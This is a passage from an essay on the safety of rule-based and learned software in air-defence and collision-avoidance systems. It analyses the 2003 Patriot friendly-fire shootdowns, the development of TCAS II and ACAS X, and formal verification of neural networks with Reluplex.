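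Hopkins also objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and has little relevance to policy. Perrow agreed with the first point, since he thought component failure accidents were far more common, but he would probably have disputed the second. He recommended that governments abandon some dangerous systems, shrink others and redesign the rest so that failures spread less easily. The third recommendation is practical for a weapon designer, and engineers changed the connections along with the software in both the drone and the X-62A.

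Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but reject Perrow's classification of industries. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as more linear, has always been dangerous. They argue that this mismatch arises partly because he compared the likelihood of accidents without comparing hazards, and partly because he gave a single rating to all designs in an industry, although two nuclear plants or two aircraft can differ greatly. By the same reasoning, "air-defence weapons are complex" is too broad to establish whether a particular battery with a particular classifier is complex.

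Perrow could answer that his theory predicts a low accident rate, since a catastrophe requires many conditions to coincide. He noted that the US government had counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the potential of the Bhopal disaster, and that none had the same result because the other conditions were missing. But this reply makes the theory hard to refute. Leveson and colleagues remark that the same collection of near-misses with nuclear weapons can be taken as proof of good luck or of effective safeguards.

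In their own view, accidents happen when people and equipment fail to enforce limits on what a system does. They illustrate this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief signals, as engineers expected. As specified, the software interpreted those signals as contact with the ground and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although no part had failed. In their terms, the software had a wrong model of the situation, and the designers had provided nothing to correct it.

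For a battery, designers using this approach start with a limit, such as "never fire at a friendly aircraft", and identify who or what enforces it. They then list the information each controller needs to do so, including the software, the crew and the distant commander. A network that labels a friendly aircraft a missile also has a wrong model, but engineers can't inspect it, so another part, such as the runtime guard, must supply the correction. Leveson and colleagues, citing Jacques Leplat, warn that accidents are most likely where two controllers share one process. If the network, the guard and the crew can all stop or permit a launch, each may rely on another to have checked the track.

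Perrow might reply that loss of control results from complexity and isn't a separate explanation. Operators fail to enforce a limit because they can't see how the parts are interacting, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. On this account, the two theories describe the same accident, but they still differ on what engineers can achieve beforehand. Leveson and colleagues think a designer can block a whole class of accidents without predicting every path to it, as the height limit did for the aircraft. Perrow thought that in some systems at least one path to a fatal accident would always remain.

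Kroll and colleagues raise a further difficulty for him by calling it a misconception that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They say investigators usually find that people knew of the danger and had organisational, political or financial reasons not to act. Perrow said much the same of Bhopal and Chernobyl, and excluded them from his theory for that reason. If most weapon accidents are like this, replacing a rule set with a network will affect them mainly through the people around it. For example, a known fault could become easier to dismiss because nobody can point to the line of code that causes it.

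The control approach does not favour learned components as such. In the Nautilus Institute essay *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, Leveson urges designers of nuclear command systems to resist "sexy, new, and untrustworthy engineering techniques". She has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, starting with a defence system that relied unusually heavily on software for its time.

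## Whether tangled rules caused the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software classified tracks by written criteria, and programmers had been upgrading it since the 1980s. The shootdowns are evidence for replacing tangled rules with one trained function only if rules that each made sense combined to give a wrong result. If the cause was one bad rule, a broken transponder or a misunderstood order, a learned component might not have prevented them.

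### The Tornado

The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. British investigators timed the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give both dates. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

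The Board called the criteria "very broad". They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely. The category was badly specified, and no second rule is needed to explain why a descending jet fell inside it.

McCarthy (2013) notes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, that the crew could have narrowed the category by typing tighter criteria into the control station if battalion headquarters had told them to, but nobody told them to. A crew can't retune a network this way, so on this point the rule set was easier to correct than a network would be.

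The Army also had warning of the fault. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, reviewed the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its crews in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He reports that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later versions, and operators did not learn about it in training.

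Several failures outside the software kept the label from being corrected. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which gave no warning in the cockpit. The Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted identification mode, would have prevented both the label and the launch. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, though this may have mattered less than it seems, since a failed power supply could have disabled that mode too. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little of the wider air picture.

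One interaction did involve a software rule, because the Patriot counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile. The Tornado's silence had therefore already helped to produce that label. When the crew asked for a reply and heard nothing, the result largely repeated evidence the system had already used, though it appeared to be a second piece of evidence.

The Board listed eight contributory factors, and only the classification criteria concern what the program did with a track. The others are the rules of engagement, crew doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its friend-or-foe procedures, the Tornado's transponder, the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder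 and found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires at a target unless someone stops it, but crews put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until a launcher returned to ready.

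On 2 April a Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier when the Patriot system falsely reported a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by collision. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

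This sequence resembles the build-up of exceptions that supporters of learned components complain about. Commanders added the standby procedure because of one accident, and it contributed to the next. The rule to fire at a ballistic missile when a launcher was ready made sense in a missile attack, and keeping launchers on standby until someone had looked again was a sensible precaution. Together they turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. But only the first rule was in the software, so a trained classifier could have replaced every classification rule in the Patriot without removing this problem.

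Official accounts of the shootdown are less detailed. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a Central Command summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary gave no reason for the mistake. A Washington Post article kept by the AI Incident Database reports that the findings took more than 20 months to appear.

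It is also unclear whether the software mislabelled the aircraft's own track or created a separate one. Hawley wrote in 2007 that it had misclassified the F/A-18, but ten years later described a false track with no missile behind it. Ding (2024) connects the two accounts in *Machine Failing*, explaining that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile path, or "ghost track". One of his sources for this is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol of MIT, described in its title as "an informed guess".

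If the ghost-track account is right, an interaction between radars produced the false track, and the rules that join echoes into tracks may have contributed. This is the only place where tangled software rules could have played a role, and the public evidence neither confirms nor excludes that they did.

| Failure | What went wrong | Did software rules interact? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado labelled a missile | One category was too broad for Iraq | No |
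| Crew's friend-or-foe check | The label already reflected the missing reply | Partly, a software rule with a crew procedure |
| Tornado's silence | Transponder fault without a cockpit warning | No |
| Battery's isolation | Equipment in transit, Mode 1 codes missing | No |
| False ballistic-missile track | Interference, perhaps between Patriot radars | Unknown |
| Launch at the false track | Standby procedure, automatic mode and an ambiguous order | Partly, a software rule with a procedure |
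| Interceptor struck the F/A-18 | Its seeker found the only real object there | No |

### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

Published counts of these incidents differ. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them successful shots at ballistic missiles and two of them the shootdowns, an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. The third incident happened two days after the loss of the Tornado, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The twelfth engagement appears to be the F-16's attack. It was friendly fire, but the battery did not fire, so 11 is the better denominator for the Patriot's own error rate.

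In the public summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also counted three incidents and nine missile engagements. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. With only nine real missiles to engage, the Patriot would have needed a rate below about one in 450,000 to keep friendly aircraft under 1 per cent of all targets. Both rates are rough, because some flights never came near a battery while others passed several. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown.

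The Defense Science Board also warned that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of the incidents. The same caution applies to later cases, such as the US Navy's shootdown of one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 and a later friendly-fire incident over Kuwait. Friendly forces shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 for quite different reasons, so blaming software for such a loss requires an official finding about the software.

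### An automatic mode from an earlier weapon

Hawley attributes the 2003 shootdowns to the Patriot's automatic mode and the Army's trust in it. He calls the system's engagement algorithms "brittle" and says a systems engineer at the main contractor once told him the company had adapted them from Safeguard.

Safeguard, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational US system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. It was built to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission, the computer ran most of the battle. That suited the task, because a wrong shot would have mattered little compared with a warhead that got through. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many aircraft and many tracks are ambiguous. Its automatic mode also gave crews few chances to influence a decision, so in practice they could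 only choose whether to use it.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. Hawley says that developers included the mode because it was available and might help in some Cold War situations. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for the slower mode, in which a person must approve each launch. The apparent success against Scuds persuaded the Army to rely on automatic operation, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. He recalls that a lead specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

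Moving Safeguard's logic to the Patriot resembles using a network outside its training conditions, since in both cases engineers apply a function built for one mix of situations to another. If Safeguard had faced 1,000 warheads and 100 friendly aircraft, with the Patriot's 2003 rate of one mistaken shot in 20,500 flights, it would have shot at a friendly aircraft in about one of every 200 such attacks. Over Iraq, where there were far more friendly aircraft, the same rate meant that two of 11 targets were friendly. The logic need not have become less accurate to produce this result.

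A network's accuracy can also collapse when its inputs look different, as happened with the radar networks that Shaya tested on new kinds of terrain. Written logic can fail this way too, and being readable did not help much in the Patriot's case, since Hawley learned where its logic came from only by asking.

### The clock error at Dhahran

A third Patriot failure came from written code that was not tangled. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud that a Patriot battery should have intercepted struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the conclusion of Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, that a software fault made the tracking calculation less accurate "the longer the system operated".

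Running time mattered because clock errors can build up, as these invented numbers illustrate. If a clock drifts by 3 milliseconds an hour, it is wrong by 0.024 seconds after eight hours and by 0.3 seconds after 100 hours. A missile moving at 1,700 metres per second covers 41 metres in 0.024 seconds and 510 metres in 0.3 seconds. A radar that uses the clock to predict where to look next would probably still find the missile after eight hours, but after 100 hours it could be looking in the wrong place.

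Technical specialists had found the error before the attack and had written a correction. According to Ding, they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. This supports the critics' claim that engineers can find faults in written code, but finding one is not enough. Shorter test runs would not have exposed the fault, just as engineers learn little about drones from a test set that contains few of them.

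A learned classifier would not have removed the clock. It would have received positions and speeds from the same tracker, so when the tracker lost the missile, the classifier would have had nothing to classify.

### What a trained classifier would have needed

If a neural network had replaced the Patriot's classification rules in 2003 and received the same inputs (speed, height, descent, direction and whether the aircraft had replied), its training examples would have determined whether it spared the Tornado. If engineers had trained it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, they would have repeated the decision that made the written criteria too broad. If nearly all the friendly aircraft in the training set had working transponders, the network would also have learned to classify an aircraft that didn't reply as a missile.

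The proportions of the examples matter as much as their variety. Call a steep descent towards the battery without a reply "the pattern", and suppose that 90 per cent of anti-radiation missiles show it, compared with one friendly flight in 5,000 (both figures are invented). If the training set holds equal numbers of missiles and friendly flights, the probability that a track with the pattern is a missile is

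0.9 / (0.9 + 0.0002) = 99.98 per cent

In a war with one such missile and 41,000 friendly flights, the pattern would appear on average 0.9 times from missiles and 8.2 times from friends, so the probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 8.2) = 10 per cent

Engineers can correct a network's output for this difference if they know roughly how many missiles to expect. Rule writers need the same estimate, and the Board complained that the Patriot's criteria did not reflect it. A crew that knew the probability was 10 per cent would still have had to decide whether to risk its own battery.

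The most useful training examples would have been friendly aircraft descending steeply with dead transponders. If one flight in 5,000 did this, engineers would have had to record about 1.5 million flights to collect 300 examples. But they could have staged 300 in a few weeks by asking pilots to switch off their transponders and dive towards a base near a Patriot radar. Someone had to think of staging these flights, and the Army's testers had already seen the software misclassify tracks. That knowledge would also have justified narrowing the written criteria, which required no new flights.

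Time would have limited the network as well. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A network that followed the whole path might have used the change sooner, but not before it began. The crew had about a minute according to the Board, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley.

The better case for a learned component is that it could have used information that the rules did not use. A Tornado is much larger than an anti-radiation missile, and its engines and wings return a different echo. A network trained on full radar returns might have learned the difference without needing a reply from the aircraft. Developers were already working on recognising aircraft from their radar returns, and on "increased use of artificial intelligence", to reduce the Patriot's classification errors. Hawley thought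 these efforts missed the basic problem, that the equipment and crew together did not classify tracks reliably enough. He was writing before today's networks, so his judgement applies more to the habit of seeking technical fixes than to what a modern classifier could do.

The F/A-18 would have been harder to save. A classifier labels the tracks it receives, and if interference produced a path like a ballistic missile's, labeling it a ballistic missile would have been reasonable. To reject the track, a network would have needed the echoes behind it, or reports from other radars that detected nothing there. It would also have needed training examples from several Patriot radars operating close together. Since investigators could not settle how the false track arose, engineers would have struggled to label or simulate such examples. Even with a perfect classifier, the order to ready the launchers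 would still have been dangerous whenever a false track appeared.

### Perrow's explanation and Ding's

Reporters and researchers blamed the shootdowns on complexity. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported experts' view that the system's "enormous complexity" left it open to mechanical, computer and human error. Hawley later called the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and Scharre wrote that they "illustrate how normal accidents also can occur in military systems".

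The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's definition well. A false track, a new procedure, an ambiguous order and an interceptor searching for a target combined in a way nobody had planned, and the people involved had seconds to understand it. The new procedure was also a safety measure, the kind of addition that Perrow expected to cause new problems.

The Tornado shootdown fits Perrow's theory less well. Its many causes did combine unexpectedly, but the two most important were already known. Tests had shown the classification problem, and the Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Perrow excluded accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes, and leaving two known faults in place for years is close to such a mistake.

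Hawley's defence is that specialists can predict what kinds of error such systems will produce, but not when or how often those errors will occur. This matches Perrow's use of "normal" for accidents that follow from a system's structure. But it fits poorly with the other half of his definition, that designers could not anticipate the accident, because people had predicted this kind of error 11 years earlier.

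Ding offers a different explanation, which he calls software development lifecycle theory. He argues that studies in Perrow's tradition start too late, after the military has received a system. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method: officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and operators try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely because controls and displays suit operators badly, developers miss hazards that operators would have pointed out, and known faults stay because it is too late to fix them. Hawley told him that one early Patriot control was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

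Ding starts his account of the Patriot with a software modernisation contract that the manufacturer, Raytheon, won in 1985. He cites the Army laboratory's own review, which began as a study of operators' alertness and ended by emphasising faulty concepts from early in development. He accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better than the rest of the case does. Dhahran may be his clearest evidence, because specialists understood the fault and had a correction ready.

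Ding's account explains the criteria used to classify the Tornado better than it explains the rest of the accident. Raytheon's development process did not break the Tornado's transponder, delay the battery's communications equipment or determine the aircraft's approach. Training also played a large part. According to an Army briefing from July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft. Raytheon used the same waterfall process to develop the software behind nine successful engagements, and Ding does not compare accident rates across many systems built in different ways.

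As a contrasting success, Ding describes a planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. But the tool scheduled flights and did not fire weapons. Ding notes that its benefits come from a single mission and that changes this rapid may be wrong for systems such as nuclear command and control.

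Another of Ding's cases comes closer to tangled software rules than either Patriot shootdown. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that the climbing airliner was descending. One possible reason, based on research by Navy officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, is that the ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone, then given the old number to a US aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received a description of the wrong aircraft. Merging duplicate tracks and reusing free numbers are both reasonable rules, but together they can cause this confusion. Ding argues that an alert could have prevented it. Using a neural network to classify aircraft would not have removed either rule.

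Ding's theory gives no reason to prefer learned components to rule sets, or the reverse. Engineers can retrain a network more often than a contractor usually revises a large program, and this would help if crews' reports reached the training set. Under a waterfall contract, those reports would arrive as late as they did for the Patriot's rules.

The Army's next major software version for the Patriot was a partial test of these explanations. Developers wrote it to correct many of the 2003 problems, and the Army added a new command post where more people could check each engagement. According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test, as were lost tracks and broken links between units. He also found that the crews had not reached their training goals before the test, so it could not show how much of the trouble came from the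 software.

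## What happened when aircraft collision-avoidance rules were replaced

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is a better-documented case of tangled rules than the Patriot. It tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and large airliners worldwide must carry it. Its successor, ACAS X, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction but takes them from a table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the table for one version of ACAS X.

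### How the rules of TCAS II work

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, which also contains that aircraft's altitude. TCAS can't detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules in detail. The software divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two aircraft 6,000 metres apart and closing at 250 metres per second have 24 seconds, which is normally short enough for an alert if their altitudes are also converging. But two that are 600 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have 60 seconds, although they are already dangerously close. The designers therefore added a modified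 time that counts down to a safety sphere around the aircraft. They also added limits for aircraft that will pass at a distance or are closing very slowly.

The software then predicts the effect of climbing or descending. It allows five seconds for the pilot to react, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity up to 1,500 feet per minute. With 25 seconds left, the aircraft gains about 39 feet while accelerating and 422 feet in the remaining 17 seconds, or 461 feet in all. The rules strongly favour a direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, and they select the mildest instruction that leaves enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to choose opposite directions.

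These steps are easy to follow, but the exceptions are not. Version 7 alone contained more than 300 separately defined changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the logic included rules "whose justification has been lost". Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *ACAS X* that Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said only a small set of people really understood the logic.

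### A fix that affected other encounters

Early versions of TCAS could not reverse an instruction once two units had agreed on directions. Their designers had assumed that pilots would obey, but some did not, so Version 7 allowed reversals. Engineers then found a new problem. If two aircraft were descending towards the same altitude, one against its instructions, the other should reverse and climb, but a rule giving priority to the aircraft with the lower identification number could prevent it. The reversal rule and the priority rule each had a sensible purpose, and the failure occurred only when both applied and a pilot disobeyed.

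*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) traces the attempts to correct this weakness. A European monitoring project first reported it in April 2000. In 2001 the US committee responsible for TCAS standards disbanded, which left no clear way to act on the report. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, while the other followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The software did not allow the reversal that would have prevented the collision.

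The committee later reconvened, and European engineers proposed a fix. One part of it, meant to prevent harmful reversals when both pilots obeyed, unexpectedly made such encounters worse, so the designers withdrew it. They also withdrew a later adjustment that improved some encounters but worsened significantly more of them.

Chludzinski, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested the final version on about 8.4 million simulated encounters designed to stress the logic. When one pilot ignored the instruction, the changes prevented 648 near-collisions and caused 40 new ones. When both pilots obeyed, the changes prevented none and caused 23. Most of these 23 involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute that TCAS told to change direction. The aircraft's slow response made the two aircraft appear to be chasing each other vertically, so TCAS reversed its instruction unnecessarily.

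Version 7.1 also introduced "Level off" to replace an ambiguous instruction to adjust vertical speed, which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction. In some simulated encounters, that change moved a later instruction by one second and caused a near-collision. Overall, the change prevented near-collisions in 60 encounters and caused them in 17.

The fix was worthwhile. These counts are not accident rates, because the simulation was designed to overrepresent difficult encounters, but they show directly how rules interact, which the public evidence on the Patriot does not. Engineers could read every line of TCAS and still needed millions of simulations to find out what a change would do. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only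 a few changes.

### How ACAS X calculates its table

In 2009, Lincoln Laboratory began work for the FAA on a replacement for the aircraft collision-avoidance rules. Engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, instead of writing rules for what the software should do. A computer then works out the best instruction for each situation.

The first part is a probabilistic model called a Markov decision process. Each state consists of the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the instruction already in force. For each state and instruction, the model gives the probability of each state that might follow a second later. These probabilities account for the chance that the pilot reacts late.

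The second part is a cost function. In Castle's example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, so one near-collision counts as much as 100 alerts. Ending an alert earns a reward of 0.0001. Reversing an instruction or demanding a faster climb adds a further penalty.

The third part, dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet. In a small invented example, altitude differences come in steps of 100 feet, a near-collision costs 1 and each second of alerting costs 0.01. Without an alert, the difference stays the same with probability 0.8 and shifts one step up or down with probability 0.1 each. After an instruction to climb, the aircraft rises one step with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays level with probability 0.1. If the aircraft are at the same altitude one second before they meet, the expected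 costs are

no alert = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

climb = 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11

The best choice is to climb, or equally to descend, and the computer stores 0.11 as the cost of this state. An aircraft 100 feet above the other should also climb, at a cost of 0.01, because saying nothing would cost 0.1. At 200 feet, no alert is best and costs nothing. The computer can now move back another second and reuse these values. For aircraft at the same altitude two seconds before they meet,

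no alert = 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.09

climb = 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.029

The computer repeats this for every state and every second, without having to list the possible flight paths, which in the full problem outnumber the particles in the universe. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the calculation may need up to 10 million states. It took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

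The fourth part runs in flight. Once a second, the software uses its sensor readings to estimate the probability of each nearby state, looks up the penalties for the possible instructions and selects the instruction with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is 0.8 for giving no alert and 0.1 for levelling off, it tells the pilot to level off.

Engineers computed the table from a model. They used radar recordings to estimate how aircraft behave and to test the result, but they did not train the table on examples of good and bad instructions. ACAS X is therefore not a learned component, and its success would not show that a trained function can replace rules safely. Some rules also remain. The airliner version keeps the TCAS method of agreeing on directions, and the software adds some penalties in flight, for instance to prevent instructions close to the ground.

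### Changing costs instead of rules

The first tuned version of the replacement reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. By the ninth version, reversals had fallen to about a third of the TCAS number, and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude had gone from 54 per cent more than with TCAS to 53 per cent fewer.

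In the example above, raising the penalty for alerting from 0.01 to 0.2 would stop the alert for the aircraft 100 feet above the other, because the 0.1 penalty for the risk of staying silent would now be lower. The alert would remain for aircraft at the same altitude, where the penalty for staying silent would still be 0.8. A change like this can affect every entry in the table, so the engineers re-simulated everything after each round. They didn't have to work out which exceptions would interact, but their changes still had side effects.

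Holland and colleagues completed nine rounds in 15 months, compared with nearly six years for TCAS Version 7.1. This comparison makes the new method look faster than it was, because the six years included validating a finished product, while the 15 months produced a prototype for a flight test. By 2014 the FAA expected a standard for ACAS X in 2018, nine years after the programme began.

The table can only be as good as its model. The 2012 version issued 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers hadn't modelled those approaches. They later made a separate table for such operations. Some behaviour looked odd but was right under the model. When two aircraft were at almost the same altitude, the table sometimes delayed its alert until it was clearer which would end up higher. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but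 they could see the delay on a plot of the table and understand the reason for it.

Simulations favoured the new system each time.

| Evaluation | Risk of near-collision against TCAS | Alerts against TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% lower | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Rosenkrans, 2014 | 40 to 60% lower | 30 to 40% fewer |

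Holland and colleagues give both figures for alerts, one in their text and the other in their summary table. In their safety simulation, pilots with TCAS had 3.6 per cent as many near-collisions as pilots with no system, and those with ACAS X had 1.48 per cent. These results come from ACAS X's developers and assume a standard pilot response. Many of the alert comparisons replayed real encounters that investigators had recorded because TCAS gave an alert, so they show the alerts ACAS X would avoid better than those only ACAS X would give. The reductions are still large, and the developers checked safety separately on millions of encounters generated from radar data.

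### Unsafe entries in the table

A table is finite, so a computer can check every entry. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this for one version of ACAS X in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each instruction, they derived a formula for the positions from which following it would prevent a near-collision. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved the formulas correct with a program that checks mathematical proofs, then compared them with the table at 648,591,384,375 points.

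At about 2.3 per cent of the points, or 15.2 billion, the table gave an instruction that could lead to a near-collision although a safe alternative existed. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same speed. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet in 22.2 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, they pass each other's altitude early and end up about 1,020 feet apart. The table tells the climbing pilot not to climb. The aircraft rises another 155 feet while levelling off, and the other descends 1,111 feet, which leaves

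1,200 − 155 − 1,111 = −66 feet

The aircraft miss each other by 66 feet. The developers traced the error mainly to how the table estimated horizontal timing and began to correct it.

The 2.3 per cent is a share of table entries, not of flights, and the entries are closest together where aircraft are in most danger. Jeannin and colleagues also assumed that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X would often issue a corrected instruction a few seconds later. Many of the 15.2 billion entries may therefore be harmless in use. But the check covered only the points listed in the table. The software interpolates between them, and the instruction it gives there can differ from the one it gives at every surrounding point.

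Still, the analysis avoided the 3/n limit on testing because it located the bad entries instead of estimating how many there might be. This was possible because the safety requirement is a short geometric formula, and engineers have no comparable formula for deciding whether a track is hostile.

### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, also tells an aircraft to turn left or right, which made its table much larger. An early prototype needed more than 2 gigabytes, a burden for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores for each instruction in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). Their loss function penalised errors more heavily when they could change which instruction scored best. The networks needed about a thousandth of the storage and performed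 about as well as the table in simulations.

The resulting prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers, such as distance and direction, and scores five instructions: no alert, and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, which fit in 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

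Training the network to reproduce the table differed from training a classifier on recorded flights, because the engineers already had a function that gave the desired answer for any input. They could generate as many correct examples as they wanted, including examples of rare situations, and measure the network's error against the table. But they could no longer check every output, because a network also gives outputs at every point between the examples.

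### Proofs about a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove statements about these networks for all inputs in a region. The method relies on each hidden unit being either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its input. Once it is known which units are on, the network's output can be calculated with linear arithmetic.

The two-unit missile classifier described earlier is small enough to check by hand. Its score is u − v − 1, where u is the scaled speed s and v is any excess of s over the scaled dive angle d. Engineers might want a proof that it never labels a track slower than 900 metres per second a ballistic missile, which means that the score stays below zero whenever s is at most 0.9. There are two cases:

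v off (s ≤ d): score = s − 1 ≤ −0.1

v on (s > d): score = s − (s − d) − 1 = d − 1 < −0.1

The score is negative in both cases, so the claim holds for every slower speed and every dive angle, including combinations that no tester would try. The same case analysis finds the fault in the four-unit network that mislabelled tracks near 500 metres per second, a band that three tests had missed. When only the network's first unit is on, the score is 100 × (s − 0.48) − 1, which reaches 1 at s = 0.5.

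A network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

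The verification program proved several properties of the prototype. For example, most of the networks never advise "no alert" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching within the specified ranges. The program also found a counterexample to another property. When the vertical separation was large and the previous instruction was to turn weakly left, one network should have either continued that turn or ended the alert, but for some input it did neither. Some other checks ran out of time.

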